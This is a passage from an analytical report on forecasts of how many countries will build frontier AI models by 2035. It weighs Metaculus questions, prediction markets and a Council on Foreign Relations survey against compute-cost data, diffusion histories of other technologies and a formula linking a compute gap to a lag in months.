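- The gap in training compute between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries on 1 January 2030. The forecast from 25 people was 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 alone took about twelve times the central figure, so the forecasters either expected China to keep close in compute or hadn't taken the largest recent models into account.
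- A formal agreement between the United States and China, before 2029, to limit the training or deployment of frontier AI. The forecast was 7%, from 178 people.
- Chinese chips. On the condition that a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, 43 people gave an 80% chance that a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips.

The grouping in the first of these questions would presumably put a French model on the American side and one from the United Arab Emirates on the Chinese side, so the forecast isn't quite about just the two countries.

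Questions about inputs have attracted more forecasters. In November 2025, 122 forecasters on Metaculus expected the United States to have 64% of the world's AI computing performance on 1 January 2028, with a range from 54% to 78%. That would leave 36% for China and all other countries combined, although the forecast doesn't cover who owns the chips or what they are used for. Only 11 people had forecast China's share of high-impact AI publications in 2027, which they put at 47%. *What will be the US:China ratio for private investment in AI* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023), which covers the period up to the early 2030s, had received 14 forecasts.

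Metaculus users have also forecast when China would first reach the frontier. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) resolved as "yes" in February 2024, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved the same way that May. Chinese models trailed by well over three months at the time, so both questions must have used a looser definition of the frontier than the one here.

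### Prediction markets

Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and trades at eight cents implies a chance of about 8%. The markets described here all closed or will close in 2026, so they are evidence about where countries stand in 2026, not in 2035.

The most relevant contract, on Polymarket, pays out if a Chinese company has the top-rated model on Arena at the end of 2026. Ties don't count. The price was 8% in a May copy of Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, with only a few thousand dollars involved. Two months earlier, the best Chinese model had been close behind the American leader on Arena, but traders evidently still thought a Chinese company was unlikely to take first place. The price predates Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it may have changed.

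In late July, separate contracts on individual companies gave DeepSeek a 2% chance of having the best model at the end of December, compared with 12% for Google, 9% for OpenAI and 3% for xAI, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Nobody had traded the DeepSeek contract, so its price is very weak evidence.

By 13 October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). That left about 3% for all other companies, including Chinese ones. Such expectations can change fast. In July, Google's chance for December had been 12%, and OpenAI went on to release a new flagship model in the autumn that tied for the top score on Epoch AI's index.

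The rival exchange Kalshi has a narrower market on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions, on 31 December 2026. In August, bids for Anthropic were close to 60 cents and there were none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Kimi K3 was ninth on the leaderboard at the time, four and a half points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The highest-placed model derived from a Chinese one was Smaug-Agentic, in fifth, which the American company Abacus.AI made by training Kimi K3 further. If open Chinese models stay good, such hybrids may become common, which would make it harder to say which country built a model.

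### What nobody seems to have asked

Three well-known forecasting groups do not appear to have published a forecast of how many countries will build frontier models in 2035, or which ones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI specialists about the technology's progress. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects public forecasts on policy questions, and the company Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in tournaments.

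The published forecasts address only part of the question. CFR's slider covers the number of builders in 2035 but not their nationality, while Metaculus and the Atlantic Council look at who will be first. A forecast for a country such as France or South Korea would have to come from evidence about money, chips and people.

| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
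| Brandt and Segal | How concentrated will frontier AI be by 2035? | April–June 2026 | 362 responses | 46% towards 2–3 actors, 54% towards dozens |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Duopoly, near-peers, five or more actors, or one dominant country by 2035? | April–June 2026 | At least 237 | Not in the written results |
| Aylward and colleagues | Who will lead in technological innovation in 2036? | November–December 2025 | 447 | United States 47%, China 44% |
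| Metaculus | Will China have the largest AI model in 2035? | October 2025 | 17 | 25% |
| Metaculus | Compute gap between largest non-authoritarian and authoritarian models, January 2030 | October 2025 | 25 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Metaculus | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029? | October 2025 | 178 | 7% |
| will_aldred and elifland (related question) | US share of AI computing performance, January 2028 | November 2025 | 122 | 64% |
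| Polymarket Explorer | Chinese company first on Arena at the end of 2026? | May 2026 | A few thousand dollars | 8% |
| Orrery | DeepSeek has the best model at the end of 2026? | July 2026 | No trades | 2% |
| 商傳媒 | Which company leads LiveBench coding at the end of 2026? | August 2026 | Not given | Anthropic about 60%; no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu |
| 吳 | Which company has the best model at the end of October 2026? | October 2026 | Not given | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% |

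## How much weight can those forecasts bear?

The published forecasts are decent evidence that experts disagree about 2035, but weak evidence about which countries will build frontier models, because the main survey didn't count countries and several forecasts about China and computing power have already proved wrong.

### One slider, two meanings

Answers to the slider question in CFR's survey can't be converted into a number of countries. Someone who expects that only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic will be able to build frontier models in 2035 should put the slider at the concentrated end. Someone who expects one company each in the United States, China and France should do the same, even though the first person expects one frontier country and the second expects three.

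Brandt and Segal describe the 46% as expecting two to three actors and the 54% as expecting dozens. That goes beyond what the slider recorded, because only its two ends had labels. A respondent who expected six builders, about twice as many as now, would probably have chosen a point on the concentrated side and been counted in the 46%.

The labels also set different standards. The Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire describes the actors at the concentrated end as "capable of building frontier systems" and those at the other end as having "independent frontier development capacity". A French company that trained a frontier model on American chips would meet the first standard but arguably not the second.

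### Who answered the survey

CFR presents its results as what experts expect and doesn't claim that the sample is representative. But most of the respondents are experts in something other than AI. While 73% rated their own familiarity with international relations at four or five out of five, 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI that highly.

Only 17% of those who gave a profession worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and Brandt and Segal's write-up doesn't give these researchers' answers separately. Readers can infer almost nothing about their views from the headline result. If all of these researchers had leaned towards concentration, about 35% of the other respondents must have done so to produce the overall 46%. If none of them had, the figure for the others would be about 55%, which is also believable.

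Most respondents (84%) were based in North America, and few were from the countries whose prospects are hardest to judge. About a dozen (5%) were in Europe and about seven (3%) in East Asia and the Pacific. South and Southeast Asia together made up less than 1%, as did the Middle East and North Africa. People in Paris or Seoul might be too hopeful about their own national programmes, but they probably also know things about them that people in Washington don't.

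The respondents' ages make little difference to the result. Those aged 65 or older made up 41% of respondents who gave an age, and they were the least likely to expect concentration. But giving the three age groups' shares (61%, 53% and 32%) equal weight produces an average of just under 49%, compared with the published 46%. That difference is smaller than the margin of error of about five points that even a random sample of 362 people would have.

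### Forecasts about computing power

Of the Metaculus forecasts that can already be checked against events, the clearest failure so far is on the gap in training compute between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. Forecasters on *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) expected a gap of 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2030. The question opened on 27 January 2025. Three weeks later xAI announced Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok 4 followed in July, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a very large Chinese model from that September, took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵. The gap in 2025 was therefore already more than eleven times what forecasters expected for 2030.

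Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max "speculative" but rates its Grok 3 estimate "likely". If we use Grok 3 instead of Grok 4, the gap is still eight times the forecast. The Grok 3 estimate would have to be about six times too high to bring the 2025 gap down to the forecast.

The forecasters could still be right, since the gap might shrink by 2030. The question's title also leaves open whose compute estimates will count. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with one from another platform. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave an 81% chance that an American organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If one does, a gap of only 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030 would mean that the largest model from an authoritarian country used at least 96% as much training compute as the American one.

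A simpler explanation is that hardly anybody was updating the forecast. It stayed between about 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ through most of 2025. In June 2026, sixteen months after Grok 3, it was 3.6 × 10²⁵ with 28 forecasters, according to the related questions beside Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*.

The forecast on whether China will have the largest model in 2035 comes from even fewer people, only nine. It rose from 5% around the end of 2024 to 22% in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out that month and may have changed some minds, but in a group this small, one or two new answers could also have caused the rise.

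Forecasters also expected Chinese companies to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP sooner than they appear to have. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) closed in January 2025 with a median forecast of 11.6 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. Grok 3 appears to have been the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the 16.1-month period ended in June 2026. No Chinese developer appears to have announced a model of that size, though one could have trained it without announcing it.

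RAND's forecasters may be making a similar mistake. They gave a 55% chance that a non-American organisation would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* relies mainly on Epoch AI's database to determine the outcome. To reach the threshold in time, a Chinese company would need to train a model with about 67 times the compute of Qwen3-Max within 20 months of Qwen3-Max's release.

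Forecasters don't always overrate China, and in one case they seem to have underrated it by a wide margin. In *What will be the US : China ratio*, by dschwarz and will_aldred, eight people expected the United States to produce 4.8 significant AI systems for every Chinese one in 2026. Stanford's counts of notable models for 2025 give a ratio of about 1.7, though "significant" systems and "notable" models may not match exactly.

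Even a correct forecast of the compute gap would have been a poor guide to the capability gap. Grok 4 took an estimated 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, which came out eleven weeks later. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a margin of error from about 140 to 153, so they may have been equally good.

### A Chinese frontier model on Chinese chips

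A forecast about the chips behind Chinese models looks much better. In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), 27 people gave a 71% chance that, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2027, at least one such model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. By October 2025 the forecast had risen to 80%. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote the question for the tournament described in Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023). It closes on 31 December 2026.

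In mid-June 2026, Chinese chips still seemed unable to replace Nvidia's. Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips to run their models, but that none of the country's top models was known to have been pretrained on them.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best candidate for a "yes". It was trained on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives about 48 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and more than 35 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4.

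It is less clear whether LongCat-2.0 is a frontier model. According to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, Meituan considers it comparable to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026. LongCat-2.0 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the ten benchmarks Meituan lists, sometimes by a tenth of a point, and Claude Opus 4.8 on three. Meituan ran many of these tests itself. If the comparison with Gemini is fair, LongCat-2.0 was about four months behind when Meituan finished training it in June, which makes it near-frontier under the thresholds used here.

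Two other candidates look weaker:

- China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, which the company trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. It came third of six models in two outside tests, and Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) considers the evidence too limited to judge how it compares with the best models.
- ByteDance's Seed-OSS series. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that the company completed its pretraining on domestic chips. They describe this as preparation for larger training runs.

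So the answer is probably "no" if a frontier model must be within three months of the best. But Metaculus has used a much looser standard. In February 2024 it accepted that China had a frontier model, though no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, then eleven months old, on the ECI. By that standard LongCat-2.0 should easily count, and the 80% forecast was a good one.

Forecasters have done well on similar questions. They gave an 81% chance to the Chinese frontier model, 83% to a frontier lab in China, and 85% to Wildeford's (2023) question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* All three resolved as "yes", but they are nearly the same question, so together they count as little more than one success. Forecasters also gave a 50% chance that a Chinese firm would place a large order for chips from the United States or its allies (Metaculus, *Will a Chinese firm make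 a large order*, 2024), which it did.

### The record on AI progress

Experts and superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI over the past year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most individual forecasts moved by no more than a point.

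At least one of the panel's short-term forecasts looks too cautious. In its spring survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR tracks this, measuring each task by how long it takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

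The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the panel's first three surveys, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% of comparable forecasts and more in only 4%. By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one measure. They expected a model to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

Some defences of the panel are fair. Many members may have answered before METR published the Mythos result, and a forecast for December can't be judged wrong in May. The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show, and the panel's organisers plan to identify its most accurate members as more questions resolve.

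Forecasters who predicted faster progress haven't always been more accurate. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. By then, AI was far ahead of people at some tasks but still worse at others.

None of these results directly tests forecasts of how many countries will build frontier models. A panel can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about which countries can afford to compete.

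### Nuclear weapons, rockets, engines and chips

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the end of that decade, about seven had them. Many other industrial countries could have built a bomb but chose not to, partly because of American security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

We can check the AI forecasts against earlier technologies without relying on anyone's opinion of AI. The numbers below are approximate because each depends on what counts as having the technology.

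| Technology | Countries earlier | Countries in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 1945, 5 in 1964 | 9 |
| Satellite launches on their own rockets | 1 in 1957, 6 by 1971 | At least 10 |
| Engines for Western wide-body airliners | 2 in 1972 | 2 |
| Leading-edge chips, counting Taiwan | At least 5 around 2002 | 3 |

The two counts that grew, nuclear powers and launching countries, have fixed standards. A country with a bomb like those of 1945 is still a nuclear power, and one with a rocket that can lift a small satellite is still a launching country. The counts for engines and chips stayed level or fell, and their standards keep rising because airlines and electronics companies want the best available.

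Spaceflight shows the same difference within one technology. At least ten countries can launch a satellite, but only Russia, the United States and China have sent people into orbit on their own rockets. No other country has done so since China first did in 2003.

The standard for frontier AI rises as models improve, so engines and chips are the closer comparisons in that respect. But each of the four differs from AI in ways that could change the result.

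Nuclear weapons and AI both matter for national security, and both need an input that a few governments can restrict: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a model. However, no treaty prevents countries from training frontier models, and a model can earn money, so AI should spread more widely than nuclear weapons have. The number of countries with such a technology can also fall, as when South Africa dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had built.

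Satellite rockets resemble sovereign AI because governments pay for their own rockets even when a foreign launch would be cheaper. Some share the cost. France, the third country to launch a satellite, now relies on Ariane, a joint European project. But unlike a frontier AI developer, a country that launches satellites doesn't have to match the world's best technology every few months.

AI know-how spreads more easily than jet-engine know-how, which is probably one reason why China is only months behind in AI. Researchers change employers, companies publish methods, and followers can study open-weight models or train their own on the outputs of stronger ones. Jet engines depend on decades of experience with materials and manufacturing, which outsiders can't learn from published papers. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce still supply the Western wide-body market, although Soviet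 factories built large engines, France's Safran makes parts of large engines with American partners, and China is developing its own.

Leading-edge chipmaking is the best comparison for cost. Around two dozen companies did it in the early 2000s, but most dropped out as each generation of factories cost more than the last. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain. The same could happen in AI if frontier models keep getting more expensive to build. However, AI developers can reproduce last year's capabilities for much less than the leader paid, while a chipmaker that has fallen behind still has to buy extremely expensive machines. This lower cost helps AI developers stay close to the leader, but it isn't enough by itself for them to reach the frontier.

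The fastest growth in any of the four histories came between 1965 and 1971, when France, Japan, China and Britain each launched a satellite for the first time, though Britain had already cancelled its rocket programme by then. If AI spread at that rate, the number of frontier countries would rise from one to five or six by 2035, far short of dozens.

Four well-known cases are a small and selective sample. Adding military drones, which many countries now build, would make wide diffusion look more likely. But a drone can be useful even if it is years behind the best.

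## What does it cost to reach the frontier, and is the price rising?

The final training run of a frontier model probably costs a few hundred million dollars, while its developer spends tens of billions a year on computing. That spending is still growing three- to fourfold a year, although the final run may have stopped getting bigger.

### What the money buys

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 costs of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts because they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

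| Costs in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

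Computing makes up more than half the costs at all three companies. Data has no separate row. The first row includes some data costs, because developers use their own chips to generate synthetic data (material that a model writes for other models to learn from). "Other" presumably includes payments to publishers and to people who write practice problems.

AI companies spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

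For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many chip-hours each model's training took and multiplied that number by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. These estimates have wide margins of error. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

If exploration accounts for most of the cost, a follower that already knows what works should be able to skip much of it. Denain and Wu point out that followers should then use a larger share of their computing for final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

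A country could count as a frontier builder without having many users, so it could in principle save most of the cost of serving them. But Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in revenue while spending $2.7 billion on serving, and a developer without customers needs another source of money for its next model. Serving is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

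### The yearly bill

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published in October 2026, gives firmer numbers than the press reports did. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its other costs, including staff, were about $8 billion.

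Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the computing bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing costs are growing fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, which has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026.

Anthropic's commitments for later years are larger still. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion, based on the same filing. The payments are spread over many years, up to twenty in some contracts.

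Fourfold annual growth must end well before 2035. At that rate, Anthropic's bill would rise from $40 billion a year in late 2026 to $640 billion in 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in 2029. All companies together were investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI in 2026. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows because they use only a minority of the chips. Once they have taken most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as factories produce more chips. A follower whose budget kept growing would then start to close the gap in compute.

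### The final run may have stopped growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Costs have risen more slowly. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

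Training Grok 4 took an estimated 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4. If Grok 4 is the most expensive run in Poleg's data, the price per operation fell by more than half in the 28 months between the two models. Chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years would produce about the same drop.

Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 don't fit the trend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal from OpenAI for slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief science officer described how the company's models had improved (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. More than a year earlier, Grok 4 had taken five times that limit. If the fivefold trend had continued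 from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million by Denain and Wu's method, assuming Nvidia chips of the H100's generation run at 25% of their rated speed and rent for $2 an hour each. Their full ranges for speed and price give costs from $120 million to $560 million. The $225 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

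This probably understates the cost of a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which uses chips far less efficiently than pretraining does. If the chips ran at 5% of their rated speed instead of 25%, each operation would cost five times as much.

Kaplan argues that the runs are small because better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they nevertheless score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 137. So OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning than from better pretraining, at least in that period.

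Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. That fits Anthropic's accounts, in which the total bill quadrupled in a year when most runs stayed small. A country that spent $225 million could pay for the final run, but not for the research needed to decide what goes into it.

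### How much cheaper does a given capability get?

Algorithmic efficiency is difficult to measure, because the best models usually combine new methods with more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two with the statistical method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and on a term *b* for the quality of its methods:

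*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The first step is to estimate *k*, the gain in capability from extra compute alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, on a scale where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.56. The second step is to measure how fast *b* has risen among the best models. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

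The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. The estimate is fivefold using the original Llama models alone, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The range across all three is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to leave it out.

A small experiment from September 2026 points to a much lower number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

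Scale could explain much of the difference. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements bring large gains only in large runs. Patel and Han's experiment also left out post-training and any methods that companies have kept secret. Sixfold a year could be about right for leading companies but too high for a developer with few chips and only published methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

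### Efficiency helps leaders too

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce two effects of falling costs.

The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year, including for the richest developer. In this model, performance is *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time for all developers.

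If every developer has a fixed budget and the same methods, the developers' ranking never changes. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have historically raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. Leaders also discover many of the new methods and have become less willing to share them. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

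When performance on a task reaches a ceiling, extra money no longer buys a useful lead, and anyone can catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Frontier AI as a whole shows no sign of such a ceiling, though some tasks within it do reach one.

### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

These ideas lead to a rough formula for how far a poorer developer should trail. Suppose the leader trains its models with *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a given capability falls *g*-fold a year. The follower can match today's leader once that requirement has fallen *R*-fold. This takes *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *R*, so:

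*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

This version assumes that the follower's compute stays the same while it waits, but followers' budgets have been growing too. If both developers increase their compute *h*-fold a year, the lag shortens to ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *h*). The table uses Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure for *g*, and the last column also sets *h* to Epoch AI's fivefold growth in training compute.

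| Leader's compute relative to follower's (*R*) | Lag with fixed compute | Lag if both grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 25 | 1.8 years | 11 months |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 16 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Under the formula with fixed compute, a lag that long implies that the leader has about 2.8 times as much compute as the follower. The real ratio appears to be far higher. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. That ratio would imply a lag of 21 months, but Z.ai was 6.9 months behind when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

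Growing budgets explain part of the difference. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, a lag of 7 months corresponds to a ratio of about 7, and a ratio of 23 corresponds to a lag of 11 months instead of 21. But Kaplan's disclosure makes fivefold growth in final training runs look doubtful for 2026, so the effect is probably smaller.

Efficiency may also be improving more than sixfold a year. At fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a seven-month lag with fixed compute corresponds to a ratio of nearly 10, which is still less than 23.

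Total budgets may be the wrong thing to compare. A leader spends much of its research compute on failed experiments that a follower doesn't have to repeat. The ratio between their final training runs can be much smaller than the ratio between their budgets, especially if the leader's runs stay under 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula also doesn't account for followers learning directly from the leader's models, for example through distillation. Tuning models to public tests may also make the measured lag too short.

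Two other assumptions make the formula underestimate how far followers lag. The first is that followers get every new method as soon as the leader has it, although leaders keep many methods secret. The second is that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. Chinese developers still trail by only a little, which suggests that they have benefited a lot from what others have already discovered. A country with the same chips but less access to that knowledge would probably lag further behind.

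The formula also gives the compute a country would need for each level used here. To stay within three months of the leader, a developer needs at least 64% of the leader's compute if both developers' budgets are fixed, or 43% if both budgets grow fivefold a year. To stay within twelve months, it needs at least 17% or 3%, respectively. These shares are only as reliable as the sixfold estimate, and China's record suggests that a follower with good access to others' methods can manage with less. Still, near-frontier models should be much cheaper to build than frontier ones.

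### Room for how many producers?

A developer pays for a model's research and training once, however many customers it has. The company with the most customers therefore has the lowest research and training cost per customer, so it can charge less and win still more of them. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, argue that this could push the market for large models towards very few producers, and possibly towards a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Scarce chips, data and specialists add to the pressure, as does vertical integration, which Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* describes, where AI companies join up with the makers of chips or of products that use AI.

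In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept 40 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its users. At that margin, it would have needed $17.5 billion in sales to cover its research computing, staff and other costs, but it had $4.5 billion. A rival with those same costs and half the customers would have lost more money. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic had grown enough to come close to breaking even.

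The argument is strongest for products such as ordinary software, where another customer costs almost nothing. Language models have cost more to serve. In 2025, Anthropic spent 60 cents of each dollar it earned on the computing that answered its users. That share has been falling. At the 2025 rate, serving users would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the company's entire computing bill. So the economics of language models are moving closer to those that Korinek and Vipra describe.

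According to a wiki entry on *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, some of the paper's own evidence points away from monopoly. Companies were undercutting one another's prices, and a newcomer had reached the top within 17 months. Short leads also work against monopoly. Epoch AI notes that open models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year, so a company can't rely for long on income from a model it has already built. But the leaders must then pay the fixed cost of building a model again every few months, which few organisations can afford.

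Reaching the frontier has so far used surprisingly little of investors' money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 but had used only about $10 billion of it, net, because revenue from customers covered much of its spending. A national project that started now would have no such revenue and would have to compete for customers with companies that do.

A government can also run a project at a loss, as many do with rockets. So even if the market can support only three profitable companies, another country could still pay for its own model.

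### What each camp of forecasters needs

The CFR respondents who expect two or three builders in 2035 will be right only if extra compute keeps producing better models and the leaders keep most of the compute used for frontier research. The leaders' spending doesn't have to keep quadrupling, and could level off at a few hundred billion dollars a year as long as no other company or government matched it.

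For there to be dozens of builders, as some respondents expect, a much bigger change would be needed. If 24 builders were all within three months of the best, the formula with fixed compute implies that each would need at least 64% of the leader's compute. The leader could then have no more than about 6% of the total used by all 24, or about 9% with growing budgets. The spending figures show no sign of a move towards such an even distribution.

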